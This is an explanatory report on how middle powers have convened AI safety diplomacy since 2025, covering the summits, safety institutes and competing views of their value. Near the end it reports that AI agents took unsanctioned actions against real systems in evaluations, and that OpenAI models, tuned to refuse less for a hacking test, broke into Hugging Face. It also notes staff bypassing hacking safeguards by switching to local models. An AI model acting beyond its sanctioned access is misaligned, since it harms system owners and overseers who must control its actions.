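# Middle powers as conveners of AI safety cooperation since 2025

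## What middle powers are and how AI safety diplomacy began

AI safety diplomacy is the attempt by governments to agree on how to handle the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that slip out of human control. It began in its present form in November 2023, when the United Kingdom invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, known as frontier AI. Since early 2025, when the US government turned away from international agreements on AI safety, other states have done much of the convening: Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India, Japan through the G7, and in autumn 2026 the Nordic countries and France. Convening means bringing governments, developers or scientists together to agree on something without any authority to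 compel them. Writers on AI call these states middle powers. They disagree about whether the meetings produce lasting coordination or only declarations, which are published statements of shared aims that bind no one and that nobody is assigned to check.

### A disputed term

Canadian officials put "middle power" into modern use in the 1940s, while governments were negotiating the United Nations. Canada and Australia wanted a say in the post-war order and argued that states able to contribute to peace and economic stability deserved one. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, trace four definitions of the term from then on. The functional definition kept the Canadian idea that a middle power is a state with a useful international role. Later scholars tried ranking states by economic and military size. In the 1990s the behavioural definition became dominant, and it describes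 a middle power as a state that works through institutions, builds coalitions and looks for compromise. More recently, some scholars have accepted as a middle power any state that calls itself one.

Robertson and Carr found problems with every definition of a middle power. Even ranking, which should be the most objective method, usually places Canada and Australia between 8th and 15th in the world, well above the middle of 195 states, and scholars leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran although their economies are of similar size. They attributed these problems to three assumptions from the 1940s that underlie every definition: that middle powers care about international affairs, prefer to act through multilateral bodies, and behave as good citizens. They tested those assumptions against the conduct of Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico over two decades, concluded that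 the theory no longer helps distinguish these states from others, and advised scholars to stop using the term.

Higgott (2026), who helped to write the behavioural definition, now calls the "good international citizen" model outdated and always overstated, but he wants to keep the concept of middle powers. He describes today's middle powers as hedging between Washington and Beijing issue by issue. They have more room to do so, he argues, because the international order has loosened, especially since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025. Many of them are in the Global South and have little attachment to the institutions that the United States built.

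Writers on AI mostly avoid the dispute over what counts as a middle power by asking whether a country hosts a company that builds frontier models. Anton Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* uses the term for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) objects that a test of wealth leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. In its definition, an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate how a model is created, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how companies deploy models there.

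In this report, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no frontier AI developer but has influence as a market, a rule-maker or a diplomatic host. Counting diplomatic hosts helps include Singapore, a city-state of about six million people that would rank low by most measures of size. The definition does not assume, as older ones did, that middle powers are good international citizens. Whether they use their position for any common purpose has to be judged from evidence.

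France and Canada are borderline cases because each is home to a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers. They take their threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, which defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outside estimates put both companies below it. Their data are from 30 July 2026, and one much larger training run could change the classification. Not everyone uses computing power as the criterion. At Bletchley, Mistral took part in the session on safety testing as one of the developers, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

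The United Kingdom is harder to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a conference paper, uses the UK and South Korea as its two middle-power cases and counts the European Union as a major power, along with the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues include the EU in their twenty middle powers. Both choices are defensible, because the EU has a very large market and the world's first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, but no company above the threshold. It takes part in the summits as one member beside France, Germany and Italy, and before the Paris meeting officials drew up a joint position, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). India fits the AI definition easily, and Leicht names it, but two specialists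 whom Robertson and Carr discuss would keep "middle power" for Canada and Australia alone and call India an "awkward power". Higgott sees India's conduct as typical of the newer kind of middle power, because it works with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean and buys Russian oil.

### Bletchley and what came out of it

On 1 November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own risk-based policies. They took on no specific duty and set no deadline beyond meeting again in 2024. They "encouraged" developers to be open about how they measure dangerous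 capabilities.

The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further and agreed with the leading developers on a plan for testing models. The companies said they would support independent evaluation of their next models, and the governments said they would build up the capacity to do it. Participants also discussed making voluntary promises legally binding, requiring proof of safety before release, and testing models early in training. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they left these ideas for later summits.

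The British government used the occasion to launch the first AI safety institute. These institutes are government-backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Their staff may examine a model before release if the developer grants access, which companies at Bletchley promised the British institute. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account in which the UK body, since renamed the AI Security Institute, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs where AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Almost every evaluation body among the twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on what it finds.

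At Bletchley the governments also backed a "State of the Science" review led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine nations (including China), the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel. Bengio notes that the panel gave only technical feedback and that neither it nor the report endorses any policy. Governments have therefore agreed to a common description of the evidence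 but can still disagree about what follows from it.

### Seoul, Paris and the American turn

South Korea held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the United States among the ten. Developers made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, and the governments agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network.

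France then held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's title no longer included the word "safety", and much of the programme covered innovation and investment. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China and India, signed the closing statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The signatories made no enforceable commitments, but pledged to widen access to AI, make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and make it sustainable for people and the planet.

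The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement, for different reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggests that the refusal stemmed partly from a wish to stay aligned with the United States. The United States reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

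Vice President JD Vance made the broader American argument from the podium. He told the delegates he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said too much regulation could kill a young industry, and that foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies were making a mistake. Trump had already revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Among other things, that order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. On 23 January Trump had signed a replacement that put American dominance in AI first. That June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

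The US refusal to sign the Paris statement mattered because most frontier developers answer to US law. At Bletchley and Seoul, their own government had joined others in asking them to accept testing. After Paris, a developer that ignored a summit promise had less reason to expect a complaint from Washington. The statement was not binding, so the refusal did not release the United States from any obligation, and Vance said he welcomed international collaboration on AI. China signed the statement, but the UK, which had started the summit series, did not, and this left the agenda more open to any country willing to host.

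Hosting gives a state real but limited influence. The host chooses the subject and the guest list and drafts the first version of the text. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) notes that although many companies and civil society groups take part in AI forums, states still decide the agenda, the text and how far to implement it. It adds that what states agree is soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. A middle power that convenes such a forum has no control over the developers' home governments. Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories but can build the practical mechanisms that support agreements. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for more than this in a speech at Davos in January 2026, urging middle powers to act together.

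### A test for lasting coordination

Whether a meeting achieved anything is hard to judge from its closing statement, since governments write closing statements to sound like achievements. Three questions make the judgement more definite:

1. **Does the work continue after the meeting?** A second declaration at a second summit is not continued work. A joint test of a model between the two summits is, and so is a report with staff, a budget and a next edition.
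2. **Does it change what a government or developer does?** The change has to be something that would probably not have happened anyway.
3. **Can outsiders check it?** Someone other than the party that made the promise must be able to find out whether that party kept it.

Joint work counts as lasting coordination if it meets all three conditions. The conditions apply to individual pieces of work rather than whole summits, because one summit can produce work of very different quality. The Bletchley Declaration alone does not meet them, because it contains nothing specific enough to check. The scientific report that governments commissioned at the same meeting clearly meets the continuation condition, and anyone can read it, but its effect on anyone's conduct is much harder to establish.

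The investigation of air accidents meets all three conditions. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the state where an airliner crashes opens an inquiry, and the states where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives. On 29 October 2018 an American-built Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia, which builds no large airliners, led the inquiry, and American investigators took part. Nobody had to call a conference, because the procedure existed before the crash, and it still exists. Boeing rewrote the flight-control software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the US regulator required the new version before it let the 737 MAX carry passengers again in late 2020. Indonesia published its final report, so anyone can compare the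 recommendations with what Boeing and the regulators did.

The same case shows the limits of the test, because coordination can last and still be too slow. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, before the Indonesian inquiry had finished. Aviation also has a binding treaty that the United States has ratified and regulators who can ground aircraft, both of which AI diplomacy lacks. If transport ministers had only signed a statement affirming the importance of learning from crashes, it would have failed the test on all three counts.

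In AI, it is hardest to tell whether diplomacy has changed conduct. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit opened. The approaching summit may have prompted them, or the companies may have had the policies ready and picked a convenient date. The timing alone doesn't show which, and similar doubts apply to most of what companies have done since.

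### Three views and six questions

People who follow these meetings hold three main views of them. Some think that repeated meetings build coordination, because officials and scientists who keep working together develop common methods and expectations. Others think that the meetings produce only declarations, since the governments and companies that matter can ignore them at no cost. A third group thinks that middle powers must first pool their resources, such as computing power, money and market access, before anyone has reason to listen to them. The record since 2025 bears on these views through six questions:

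- Does the list of research priorities that scientists agreed in Singapore outlast the meetings?
- Does the OECD's reporting framework, a questionnaire on how companies apply a G7 code of conduct, change what developers do?
- Did India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 leave commitments behind?
- Do the safety institutes of South Korea and Canada keep working between summits?
- Do shared principles become duties in national law?
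- Can governments act without the United States and China?

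## The view that repeated meetings build coordination

People who favour convening expect progress to come from repeated meetings, and rarely claim that one summit changes much. They think people who meet every few months will come to use the same words for the same risks, and then the same tests, until customers and regulators expect companies to pass those tests. This idea can be called convergence through practice, because participants don't have to agree on principles first.

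Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe founded AI Safety Connect to organise such meetings. It practises Track 1.5 diplomacy, which brings together serving officials and private experts, according to Just Security's *Cyrus Hodes*. The group meets at each AI summit and again at the UN General Assembly because Miailhe thinks safety discussions need "a faster tempo", as he said in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided* (2026), Hodes saw institutions slowly taking shape but asked whether they were building toward anything durable, or whether rivalry between the United States and China was hollowing them out.

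### From a meeting to a rule

On this view, coordination begins with a host that can invite both the United States and China. A middle power with working relations with both can do this more easily than either of them can. American and Chinese scientists both took part in the 2025 meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls some middle powers "technological swing states" and argues that research on the US–China rivalry often overlooks their part in it. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, makes a smaller claim for her country. She told the New Delhi session that small states cannot dictate rules for AI systems that come from elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy.

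Once they meet, participants need common terms and tests, which are hard to agree on. In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, Tewari and Hickok (2026) reported on two sessions held on 17 February 2026, in the week of the New Delhi summit. The participants broadly agreed on transparency and preventing harm but could not agree on which harms came first, which one of them called a "tyranny of small differences". They proposed starting joint work on harms that communities already experience and leaving the definitions for later.

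The network of AI safety institutes agreed at Seoul is the best example of a meeting that led to shared testing. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding governments listed the "exchange or joint creation of evaluations" among the possible steps. The members later ran a pilot test using the UK's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot. Their promises are loose, however. The mission statement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, qualifies each of its plans for joint testing, interpreting results and including other countries with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

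Tests then have to become standards. Teo compared this with aviation, where authorities set the distance between aircraft using a runway only after research, trials and simulation. If two governments accept the same test, a developer can run it once and show the result in both places, even if the countries' laws differ. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2026) calls this "functional equivalence", meaning that governments ask whether a partner's rules give the same protection, whatever form the rules take.

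Finally, someone with money or authority has to ask for the standard. A hospital buying a diagnostic system could demand the test results, and an insurer could charge more without them. Tewari and Hickok's participants wanted large institutions to write such requirements into their purchasing, which would improve practice without waiting for legislation. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a stronger proposal from Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want middle powers to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. These are proposals, and there is little evidence that buyers or insurers already act this way. Regulators have gone a little further. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes how the voluntary reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima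 Process can connect to transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for the whole sequence, and participants in the February sessions cited it. Decades of institutional work there produced a shared vocabulary for software flaws and a habit of exchanging information. The CVE list, for instance, has given publicly known flaws common numbers since 1999, though it has no legal force of its own. In 2021 the US government used those numbers in an order telling federal agencies which flaws to fix and by when. That step took 22 years, however, and it happened inside one country, where the government could give orders to its own agencies and did not have to persuade a rival.

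### Why rivals might share safety research

The case for bringing rivals together rests on mutual interest. If American researchers find a way to stop a model from copying itself without permission, the United States loses little when China uses the method too, and gains some protection, because an escaped model could spread across borders. But the leading country would give up the most under a limit on how capable models may become, and each side has reason to fear that the other will cheat. Rivals might therefore agree on research into managing risk long before they agree on limits.

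*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) developed this argument with examples from the Cold War and after. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Rivals have also cooperated to reduce suspicion and to split costs. The Open Skies Treaty let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and partners shared the costs of the International Space Station.

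Bucknall and colleagues examined four dangers of cooperating on AI safety and how far each applied to four kinds of research. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

| Area | Examples | Why sharing may be safe | Why sharing may be risky |
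|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much computing power a developer used, or what data it trained a model on | They mostly confirm claims that the parties already know about | Inspectors could learn about chips and data-centre security |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | They write down existing knowledge | States may bend the standards to suit themselves |
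| Infrastructure | Testing software, a shared computing cluster | Testing software reveals little | A partner could use shared computing power to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias, or for skill at cyberattacks | Tests for bias and false content involve few secrets | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also help to improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and protocols the easier areas, but did not advise against working on the other two. They reasoned through each danger without measuring how much information past projects had leaked, and left the benefits of each area for later work.

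The same analysis also limits the case for repeated meetings. Tests for bias are safe to share, but tests for cyberattack or weapons skills may expose secrets, so rivals will find it hardest to cooperate on the evaluations that matter most for catastrophic risk. The institutes' joint tests show little about whether rivals can overcome this problem, because China was not among the network's founding members.

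There is some evidence that rivals keep sharing research when diplomacy stalls. The China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) found that American and Chinese cooperation on AI governance research intensified under the second Trump administration, even as cooperation on policy broke down. The closer research ties did not restore cooperation on policy.

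### What speakers asked for in New Delhi

AI Safety Connect made this case to ministers at the summit in India in February 2026. According to New Kerala's *Global Leaders Unite in Delhi to Forge AI Safety Cooperation Framework*, Hodes complained there that "the word safety keeps missing from the title" and said the group aimed to put it back. At the session on 20 February, Eileen Donahoe, a former US envoy for digital freedom, argued that middle powers and developing countries could influence AI safety by pooling resources, using their weight as markets and trying out new kinds of regulation.

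The other speakers' requests were more specific:

- Mathias Cormann, Secretary-General of the OECD, wanted shared reporting of AI incidents, which could grow into an international response centre.
- Teo wanted better testing tools within a year and an updated list of research priorities for Singapore.
- Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, wanted agencies with the power to enforce standards, and lasting institutions for the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which south-east Asian governments set up in 2025 while Malaysia chaired their association.
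- Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted richer countries and companies to help poorer ones build safety into systems from the design stage.

Deo's warning applies most directly to convergence through practice. He said that standards look strong on paper but have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Malaysia's neighbours could adopt identical tests and still have nobody to act when a company fails one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, questioned the priorities. He thought the main danger was the race inside the leading laboratories and called for a slowdown. Cormann answered that there was no single fix and that governments had to catch up in every area at once.

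### Networks that outlast a statement

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, has made the most careful recent case for meetings. Its researcher Bella Wilkinson told another New Delhi panel that worldwide consensus on AI governance was out of reach but that coalitions could still agree on some priorities, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). In October 2026 the institute applied similar reasoning to a September joint statement led by Norway and Finland, in which twenty countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models.

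Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) conceded that the statement was "just a call to action", but suggested it might show middle powers creating the tools and networks they need to coordinate. It urged the UK, which had not signed, to help, arguing that Britain could drive coordination among middle powers while taking a leading role in AI security. Britain will soon have an opportunity to do so, because it will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised the UN General Assembly that his country will lead work on a global agreement.

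Some of the links this argument calls for have since appeared. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October, with plans for common standards, regular exchanges on testing methods and possibly staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

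The September statement can't account for all of this, because the British–Canadian partnership dates from May 2024 and the Norwegian one extends a broader agreement of December 2024. Both texts also rely heavily on words like "explore". Stronger evidence of coordination would be a joint test by British and Norwegian staff, or an incident report from one government that the other had acted on.

### What the view predicts

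If repeated meetings build coordination, their texts should become more specific and institutions should form between them. The meetings have recurred. The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, with a second due in May 2027, and Geneva will host the next AI summit in June 2027. But recurrence alone proves little, and what governments do between meetings matters more. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of "scripted national statements" and recommended using the months before the second Dialogue to consolidate points of agreement and prepare more structured proposals.

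The record on institutions is better, though much of it is early. The International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes came out of US-supported summits, so neither is evidence that middle powers can create such bodies without American help. The ASEAN network is a more useful case to watch.

The texts count against the view. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the New Delhi Declaration omitted any reference to frontier AI, and that companies' pledges there dealt much less with severe risks than their pledges in Seoul. The September statement could support the view because it dealt only with frontier models, but a smaller group of countries wrote it, without the United States or China. If texts become specific only when rivals are absent, the view can no longer rely on its first step, in which a host brings rivals together.

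### Whether easy agreements lead to hard ones

One objection is that governments agree on research and vocabulary because they give up nothing by doing so, and that such agreements are no guide to what they will do when they have a lot to give up. The United States currently prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Chatham House. The two countries could study verification together for ten years and still refuse to let anyone verify them. Leicht goes further, arguing in *What AI Summits Are For* that the summit series will never lead to international governance.

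The best reply comes from nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect for years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and compared methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a step that helped advance arms control. This technical work, of a kind that looks easy, removed an obstacle to a difficult agreement. The two governments then agreed on stricter verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

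But the two governments had already agreed on the limit and lacked a way to trust each other's compliance. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI capability. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that shared methods help once leaders want a deal. The United States and China have shown signs of wanting one on narrow questions. They agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

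Leaders may also change their minds suddenly. In March 2026, Chatham House (2026) judged global coordination close to impossible under present conditions and advised states and companies to prepare for the period after an AI-driven crisis, when coordination might become possible. On this view, meetings are worth holding even if they change nothing now, because officials will need tested methods and counterparts they already know when politics shifts. Organisers could justify almost any meeting this way, but the justification holds only if the meeting leaves behind something people could use in a crisis, such as an incident-reporting channel that staff already operate.

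## The view that meetings produce only declarations

Sceptics doubt that agreements made at these meetings affect the companies that build frontier models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the most developed case for this view. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and addresses his argument to people who campaign about them. In his account, these campaigners treat middle powers as a way to influence AI development in the United States and China. They press for laws in Brussels and collect signatures for treaties, hoping that American laboratories will change how they build models. Leicht thinks this approach was always unlikely to work and now has no chance.

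### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* begins with the EU AI Act, the leading attempt to regulate foreign developers through domestic law. The Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Leicht considers the Code's safety chapter effective. But if a duty became expensive, a developer could ask the US administration to intervene, and he does not expect Europe to insist under threat of retaliation. The Code makes developers more open about their safety work, but he suspects that it adds little to the transparency rules in California's Senate Bill 53.

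Leicht expects even less from international agreements. In September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts used the UN General Assembly to call for global "red lines", meaning AI uses or abilities that every state would prohibit. Leicht suspects that most of the powerful people who decide AI policy have never heard of the call. He argues that any US government will insist on full control over AI development at home, because it sees the technology as strategic and because resisting foreign rules wins votes. In an earlier essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argued that Washington needs little from other countries on this subject because it could mostly use federal or state law to change how companies build or release models.

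Foreign rules have sometimes worked. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, led many companies outside Europe to change how they handle personal data. Leicht argues that such laws work best the first time, while mid-level officials negotiate them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice. The AI Act began as a technical measure on consumer products, but when AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened compromises that their officials had reached, and nearly let it fail. Leaders everywhere now see AI as their own responsibility, and the US administration watches closely for foreign rules on American companies. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic president to give the Europeans a say again.

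Leicht therefore wants middle powers to govern deployment, meaning how people and companies use AI inside their borders. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, so he wants those governments to pay for defensive technology, perhaps from their growing military budgets. He also wants them to prepare for income to move from domestic workers to American AI laboratories that they cannot tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the economic case that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht still sees a modest use for summits, where he thinks governments can compare national strategies and negotiate what he calls "export-import deals".

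He thinks that summits are useless and that the campaign for outside pressure does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and announcing a plan to constrain the United States from abroad makes Washington more likely to reject treaties. Advocates who ask a government to use its bargaining power for a global cause also lose influence over that government's own AI policy.

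### Replies to Leicht

Whether European rules can change a model sold worldwide depends partly on what compliance involves. Schwab and colleagues present two researchers' opposing views. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for Europe and minimal disclosure elsewhere. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, so companies that sign it will find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to build a separate model for each market.

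The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gives Christoph some support. According to Just Security, when people used Grok to create sexualised deepfakes, authorities in major jurisdictions responded within days, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. National law thus changed what the company did in those places. The case is weaker evidence about the Code's measures against severe risks, because a company can switch a filter on or off by country much more easily than it can retrain a model. It also leaves open Leicht's political objection that Washington would step in before Europe enforced anything costly.

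*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a forum post, disputes his claim that no agreement can bind a great power on a strategic technology, pointing out that international law on nuclear weapons emerged at the height of the Cold War. Part of that law began with Ireland, a small state without nuclear weapons, which proposed limits on their spread at the UN in 1958. The General Assembly unanimously passed an Irish resolution in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty mostly restricted those countries. Middle powers that want limits on frontier AI are asking the leading states to restrict themselves, which is a much harder request.

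Public attention may also help regulation. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The tests are voluntary, and some companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period. Still, Trump was now asking for tests after revoking Biden's testing requirement. Leicht can fairly answer that Washington acted on its own worries and no foreign government forced it to, but the order seems to weaken his claim that the politics have turned against regulation for good.

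Leicht's advice to concentrate on deployment has a drawback that Schwab and colleagues make clear. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety tuning, and every product built on the model has the same ability. A government that regulates only use can address that ability only after it exists. Leicht could accept this and still argue that middle powers cannot influence how models are trained. Some of his critics think middle powers could do so if they joined their markets.

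### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House study from March 2026 that advised governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis, is just as pessimistic about present diplomacy. It says that better-designed summits cannot overcome the obstacles. Companies hold most of the information about what their models can do, and regulators largely rely on what companies choose to show them. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, while a December 2025 forecast put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion. The United States and China each put national advantage before cooperation. The UN cannot overrule them, and its consensus decisions tend to include only what nobody objects to.

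A crisis could change this, they argue, because leaders would then pay a higher price for doing nothing than for coordinating, and opponents would briefly lose their power to block. They compared three past crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit all the major economies at once. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, created the Financial Stability Board and agreed new capital rules for banks.
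- **The WannaCry attack of May 2017** infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.
- **The Covid-19 pandemic** killed more than seven million people by official counts and produced little lasting machinery. Governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

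From these cases they concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules if the harm is undeniable and falls about equally on all the major powers, if people already trust the experts in the field, and if an institution able to coordinate already exists. They want governments to draft agreements in advance and to give AI safety institutes formal emergency duties. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had drafted it years before other governments were ready to agree.

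Leicht had reached a similar position in 2025. He suggests that the most useful model may be the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which dealt with one risk from one country and won Chinese and Russian support although the United States had driven it. He also takes the deal's failure to last as a warning. He expects AI agreements to be narrow and to come from leaders in emergency meetings, so he wants short, modular proposals ready for them. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he thinks officials from middle powers such as Switzerland, Qatar and India could then matter as hosts and intermediaries.

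Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises to show how a crisis can lead to rules, but this comparison cannot establish that rules require a crisis. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is difficult to reconcile with such a requirement. Without a disaster forcing them to act, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other states agreed to keep military activity off the continent and to let each other inspect their bases. But these states had far less at stake in Antarctica than the United States and China have in AI.

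### Whether July 2026 was the crisis

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. A few days later OpenAI said its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had made them less likely to refuse. In Hendrix (2026), *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, Graham Webster of Stanford University described how Hugging Face's staff first turned to American models for help, ran into safeguards against hacking, and then used Chinese models that they could run on their own computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar incidents that month, according to Schwab and colleagues.

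These incidents had only some of the features that Wilkinson and colleagues thought a productive crisis needs. OpenAI's admission settled who was responsible, although some observers suspected the company of advertising its models' power. Cybersecurity also has experts whom governments trust. But the attack killed nobody and shut down no hospital or bank. An American company's models had attacked a company based in the United States, so Beijing had no injury of its own to respond to. The network of AI safety institutes could share technical information, but Chatham House had noted in June that it was not designed for political action.

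WannaCry is the closest precedent, and it led mainly to national reforms. The response to the July hack looks similar so far. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would strengthen its cyber defences and consider a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House. The joint statement that Norway and Finland led in September called for controls on frontier models but imposed none. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which is closer to what the crisis thesis predicts. However, the hack cannot fully explain the channel, because the two governments had said in May that they would reopen their talks on AI safety.

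Few close observers treated July as the turning point. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on US–China cyber discussions for more than a decade, told Hendrix the hack was a "bolt of lightning". But he expected Washington and Beijing to agree on nothing until a larger incident forced them to. Webster was more hopeful, because both governments fear criminals armed with AI and had quietly begun to talk. Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that several AI controversies were growing at once and might merge or die out separately. He thought American politicians would feel obliged to act in 2027, after the midterm elections.

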